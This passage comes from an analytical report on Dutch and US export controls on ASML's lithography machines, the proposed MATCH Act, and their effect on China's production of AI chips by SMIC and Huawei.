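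Part of the Dutch list became European law on 15 November 2025, when the European Commission's revised Annex I began to cover immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. The Dutch government removed these machines from its national list in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025), and customs converted existing licences automatically. Little changed for ASML in practice, but the Netherlands can no longer abolish the control on these machines on its own. The 1970i and 1980i, the throughput upgrades and the computational lithography software remain under national control.

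### Spare parts, servicing and the limits of Dutch law

Immersion machines need regular calibration, repairs and new parts, so control over servicing gives a government some power over machines that have already left the country. Dutch law controls servicing only in part. Spare parts and software need a licence if they are specially designed for a controlled machine. The control list does not include an engineer's repair work in a Chinese factory, though passing on controlled technology during that work would still require a licence.

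According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan in practice let their companies service equipment in Chinese factories, even equipment the companies can no longer sell there. American toolmakers are not allowed to do the same at the restricted plants.

CSIS traced this difference to wider gaps in allied law. The United States can:

- restrict named companies through its Entity List;
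- prohibit support for advanced chip production in China, even when the support involves no controlled product;
- use its foreign direct product rule to control goods made abroad with American technology.

The Netherlands has no equivalent of the US Entity List and would have to use sanctions to restrict a named firm. It controls services only when they relate to weapons of mass destruction, and unlike the US government, it does not treat advanced chipmaking as related to them. It also has no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule. CSIS noted that after Japan tightened controls on chemicals for South Korean chipmakers in 2019, Japanese firms moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea.

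The lack of an entity list matters less for the immersion machines than for unlisted goods, such as dry lithography machines or general-purpose parts. Dutch officials consider the end user of every listed machine, so they can refuse SMIC without naming it in a law. Moving production would also be much harder for ASML than for a chemicals firm. CSIS did not think missing powers were the whole explanation, since the Dutch and Japanese governments had introduced their 2023 controls under existing law and could have acted sooner. In its view, the months between announcement and enforcement allowed Chinese firms to stockpile equipment.

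### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced a bill to close these gaps by pressuring allies. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, sponsored it in the House, and the Republicans Jim Risch and Pete Ricketts and the Democrat Andy Kim sponsored it in the Senate.

The US House of Representatives' draft *MATCH Act* of 27 March 2026 would abandon the distinction on which the Dutch rule rests by covering all immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Governments would have to refuse sales of these machines to anyone in China, except to existing factories owned by companies based elsewhere. A second set of restrictions would apply to plants that make advanced chips and to any facility of SMIC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or Chinese toolmakers. Those sites would lose access to nearly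 all equipment and to servicing, including remote troubleshooting, software updates and training.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. US officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a country that was taking concrete steps. After that, the US government would have to impose the controls itself on equipment from any country that had not complied. To do so, it would again set the de minimis threshold at zero, this time for far more products. It could also claim authority over any tool containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. CSIS had concluded that similar wording in a US rule of December 2024 covered effectively every chip on earth. The US government could lift its controls once an ally had adopted equivalent ones, and the act would expire after five years.

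The sponsors argue that the present system has too many loopholes. Baumgartner says that Chinese firms use front companies and route purchases through third countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill would cover subsidiaries and affiliates automatically, and a future president could not relax the restrictions without Congress. The sponsors also want to end the advantage that Dutch and Japanese firms have over American ones. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these tools China "can't make their own chips" and probably would not be able to for years. His claim is too strong for ordinary chips, many of which don't need immersion lithography, and Chinese firms have reportedly begun mass-producing their own immersion machines. The argument about servicing is stronger, because a ban on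 new sales doesn't affect machines already in Chinese factories.

In June 2026, US suspicions also emerged that an EUV machine had reached China, but ASML denied this. The company has never shipped one there, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). EUV exports already need a licence, so a machine in China would point to a failure of enforcement rather than a gap in the list.

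The Dutch government mainly objects to the United States deciding what ASML may sell. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who questioned ministers about the original chip deal as a member of parliament in 2022, lobbied against the US bill in Washington in June. On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

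The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, took the same position. "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," he said on 30 November, as quoted in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), a Chinese state media article that emphasizes the split between allies. Chinese regulations of 7 April 2026 also allow the government to take countermeasures against foreign laws that it considers unlawfully extraterritorial.

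ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues, much as Wennink argued in 2023, that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. JPMorgan estimated that the bill could reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

The sponsors have made some concessions. A redraft of 16 April dropped a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools and softened the automatic refusal of servicing licences. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the version under negotiation in early December, ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned from doing so. How much this helps ASML depends on how often the US government grants permission, since American licence requirements for chip exports to China have often worked as bans.

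Supporters of the MATCH Act chose to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of the act by July, when senators prepared to add it and two bills on AI chips to their defence bill. Democrats then voted against opening debate on the defence bill, over its cost and the Iran war. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include all three measures, and on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include them. 葉 reported that, according to a senior European official, the White House had described the MATCH Act to the EU as Congress's own initiative. On 5 December the act was not yet law, and Congress was aiming for a final vote on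 the defence bill before its year-end recess.

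## Have the controls limited China's supply of AI chips?

China makes far fewer AI chips than it wants, in large part because of export controls. It is much less clear how much the Dutch rule contributed. Chinese chipmakers spent more on ASML's machines after the rule than before, and in 2026 a shortage of memory limited Huawei's output more than a shortage of lithography did.

### What China bought from ASML

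The table shows ASML's sales of machines to China, excluding servicing. China's share of sales comes from Counterpoint Research for 2022 and 2023, heise online's *Lithography systems* (2025) for 2024, and the investor site Finviz for 2025. Multiplying each share by ASML's worldwide machine sales gives the value in euros. The last row is ASML's January 2026 forecast, from Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, which is not strictly comparable because it includes servicing.

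| Year | China's share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15% of machine sales | about €2.3 billion |
| 2023 | 29% of machine sales | about €6.4 billion |
| 2024 | 41% of machine sales | about €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% of machine sales | about €8.1 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 20% of total sales | €6.8 to 7.8 billion |

ASML's sales to China nearly tripled in 2023, the year the rule took effect. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 46 per cent in the third, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), and was still 39 per cent in the fourth. The surge therefore came between the announcement of the controls in March and the end of the year, while ASML still had a licence to ship its newest immersion machines to China.

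Some of this was surely buying ahead of the rule, but ASML attributed it to a backlog of orders. Wennink told shareholders that Chinese customers had received far fewer machines in the previous two years than they had ordered, because world demand exceeded supply. When other customers postponed deliveries in 2023, ASML used the machines to "backfill" the Chinese orders, as TechPowerUp reported. ASML also wrote in its *Annual Report 2023* (2023) that it could not meet demand for DUV machines, "particularly in China". Orders from 2021 or 2022 cannot have been a response to a rule announced in March 2023, though the buyers may already have feared such a rule.

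Chinese customers spent a record €8.9 billion on ASML's machines in 2024, when its newest immersion models were largely off limits. Most of the money went to machines that were still legal to sell, such as dry models and, for factories making older chips, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. Buyers may again have been trying to get ahead of the next restriction. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that in July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASMI both expected Chinese purchases to fall because chipmakers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. CSIS concluded that many of the machines had probably not yet been installed. A machine sold in 2024 may therefore not have added to chip production until much later.

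China's share of ASML's sales fell by eight percentage points in 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* attributed to the American and Dutch export rules. But sales to China fell by only about 10 per cent in euros, and more than half of the drop in share came from ASML's growth elsewhere, especially in EUV. In ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, its finance chief called the Chinese DUV business "stronger than anticipated". DUV machines made up 49 per cent of ASML's machine sales that year. Since China cannot buy EUV machines, it must have bought at least 60 per cent of the DUV machines by value.

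These figures do not separate immersion machines from dry ones, or SMIC's advanced lines from factories making chips for cars. But the Dutch rule did not cut China off from DUV lithography.

### What SMIC and Huawei made

At the end of August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, identified the process within days. SMIC had made the chip before the Dutch rule took effect, on machines it already owned. The chip is therefore not evidence against that rule, although many commentators saw it as proof that export controls had failed.

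A later Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, is more relevant. In December 2025 TechInsights found that it was made with a newer SMIC process, N+3, which was denser than SMIC's earlier 7 nm technology but still well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC thus kept improving for two years after the rule, but only reached about half the density of TSMC, its main foreign competitor.

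AI accelerators are much harder to make without defects than phone chips because they are larger. SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders have to rely on assumptions. Epoch AI assumed that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

The same calculation gives a yield of about 18 per cent for a die of 665 square millimetres, roughly the size of each of the two processor dies in Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C. The yield rises to about 35 per cent for a die of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size of each of the two in its 2026 successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies mainly to improve yield, because it expected to rely much more on SMIC for the new model. If the 70 per cent assumption is right, the change roughly doubled the share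 of working dies but left less silicon in each accelerator.

Estimates of cost are just as rough. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, the version with faster memory, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The Nvidia chip has almost seven times the computing power on paper, so it offers about 3.4 times as much per dollar. The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some work. These are selling prices, which a subsidy or a thin profit margin could keep low even if SMIC's production costs are high.

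Epoch AI's central estimate of Huawei's output is 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch based the 2026 figure on estimates of how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many accelerators that memory would supply.

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
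| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Epoch AI's total matches the 1.5 million that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, Huawei expected to ship. The match is weak support for the total, because half of the total comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR. The smuggling figures are the weakest. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and describes the result as highly speculative.

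Even so, the estimate points to memory as the bottleneck. The 1.5 million accelerators need two working dies each, or 3 million in total, and Fedasiuk and Torres thought China's DUV machines could print millions. Epoch AI treats high-bandwidth memory as the limit on Huawei's production this year, and only 240,000 of the accelerators would have Chinese-made memory of this kind.

China's supply of AI chips, whatever its exact size, is too small for the Chinese market. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

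### The gap in computing power

Huawei is further behind Nvidia in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI compares the two by converting their output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) with the same theoretical computing power. Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million to 23 million. Huawei's output is thus less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or at most 6 per cent given Epoch AI's uncertainty range. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises the gap as roughly 25-fold. The gap is probably wider in practice because Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware.

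Satellite images offer another way to study the gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They counted the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to calculate how much power the computers inside could use. They then matched each building's opening date to the chips Huawei was selling a few months earlier.

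The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the top of it would be about 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 by early 2028.

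This compares two sites, not two countries. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. The site also shows little about what SMIC can do with Dutch machines, because much of its computing power may come from chips made in Taiwan. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through another company.

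### China's own lithography machines

If China could make its own immersion machines, Dutch licences would matter much less. News about Chinese machines can be misleading, because a new machine goes through several stages before it affects the supply of chips. After the toolmaker delivers it, the chipmaker tests it for months, checking overlay, reliability and yield, and only then moves real products onto it. A toolmaker can therefore be in "mass production" of lithography machines, meaning that it is building them in series, before any factory uses them to mass-produce chips.

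In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. A year later Chinese firms had reportedly begun series production of immersion machines, which would mean deliveries in 2026. Neither report is evidence that a chipmaker is using these machines to produce advanced chips in volume. A machine that prints 28 nm chips well can still be unable to align a chip's layers accurately enough for 7 nm.

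China's work on EUV is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects SMIC to have nothing better than 5 nm-class technology until at least the end of the decade.

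These projects began before the 2023 controls. CSIS points out that a Chinese government roadmap from September 2015 called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. If series production of immersion machines began in 2026, China missed the first target by more than a year.

### Did the controls work?

Supporters argue that the controls keep China's production small and expensive. Epoch AI concludes that they have made competition "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank CFR, goes further and argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That claim is plausible only for accelerators with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, for which Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap at almost 200-fold. A hundredfold increase in Huawei's whole output would take it well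 past Nvidia's present level.

Critics say that the controls came too late, left too many machines on the market and pushed China to develop substitutes. If too many machines were available, governments should have been stricter, but stricter rules could make things worse if, as ASML's managers argue, restrictions speed up Chinese competitors.

There are signs that Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular AI models and are starting to be useful for training them. But labs may be using them because Nvidia's chips are hard to get, as one would expect if the controls were working. Epoch AI also reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete the run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

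CSIS's market data offer a partial test. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought in China. The research firm Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15 per cent. On either estimate, Chinese firms could not replace most foreign equipment, so losing access to a particular Dutch machine mattered. But foreign companies still supplied at least 85 per cent of a rapidly growing market, which supports the complaint that too much equipment remained available.

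CSIS found no simple link between export controls and faster Chinese toolmaking. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had grown very quickly since 2015, but its growth slowed somewhat after 2021. One explanation is that the 2022 and 2023 controls cut these firms off from foreign parts and expertise. Another is that their customers were stockpiling imports.

CSIS also gives an example that supports the critics. In 2019, before any significant US controls applied to the memory maker YMTC, fear of future restrictions led it to put more than 800 people, at the company and its suppliers, to work on replacing American technology. CSIS accepts that controls increased China's desire for its own equipment, but argues that this desire is not enough to produce the machines.

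The data end in 2023 and 2024, when the Dutch rule had barely taken effect, and the research figures leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries and SMEE, China's best-known lithography company. Because of these serious gaps, the data cannot be used to determine whether the rule made Chinese lithography advance faster, though they are good evidence that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. In the risk section of its *Annual Report 2025*, ASML lists new competitors "driven by the ambition of self-sufficiency", but it does not say how much of that ambition is due to export controls.

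### Separating the Dutch rule from everything else

Several restrictions affect the same factories, and most of the visible gap between SMIC and TSMC comes from the restriction on EUV machines, which predates the 2023 rule. Without EUV, SMIC has to use multiple patterning on its finest layers, even with ASML's best immersion machine. In 2023, SMIC lost access to immersion machines with better overlay and higher speed.

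The American controls, which came at almost the same time, limited SMIC's access to other chipmaking equipment and later to older immersion machines, so a low yield at SMIC could be due to any of these restrictions. Without the Dutch rule, the US government might also have tried to block the newest immersion machines itself, so SMIC might still not have been able to buy them freely.

China's output of AI chips also depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. If better overlay had raised the yield of Huawei's 400 square millimetre dies from 35 to 45 per cent, SMIC would have got almost 30 per cent more working dies from the same wafers. But in 2026 many of those dies would have had no memory to go with them, because the US government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and Chinese production was only starting to grow. Huawei also raised its output in 2025 by using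 dies it had obtained from TSMC, which were not made on SMIC's machines.

The Dutch rule may matter more later, as memory becomes less scarce. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold. Huawei will then gain more from additional and better processor dies, and SMIC's yields will have a greater effect on how many accelerators Huawei can sell. The controls could also slow the growth in memory that the forecast depends on, because memory makers use immersion machines too.
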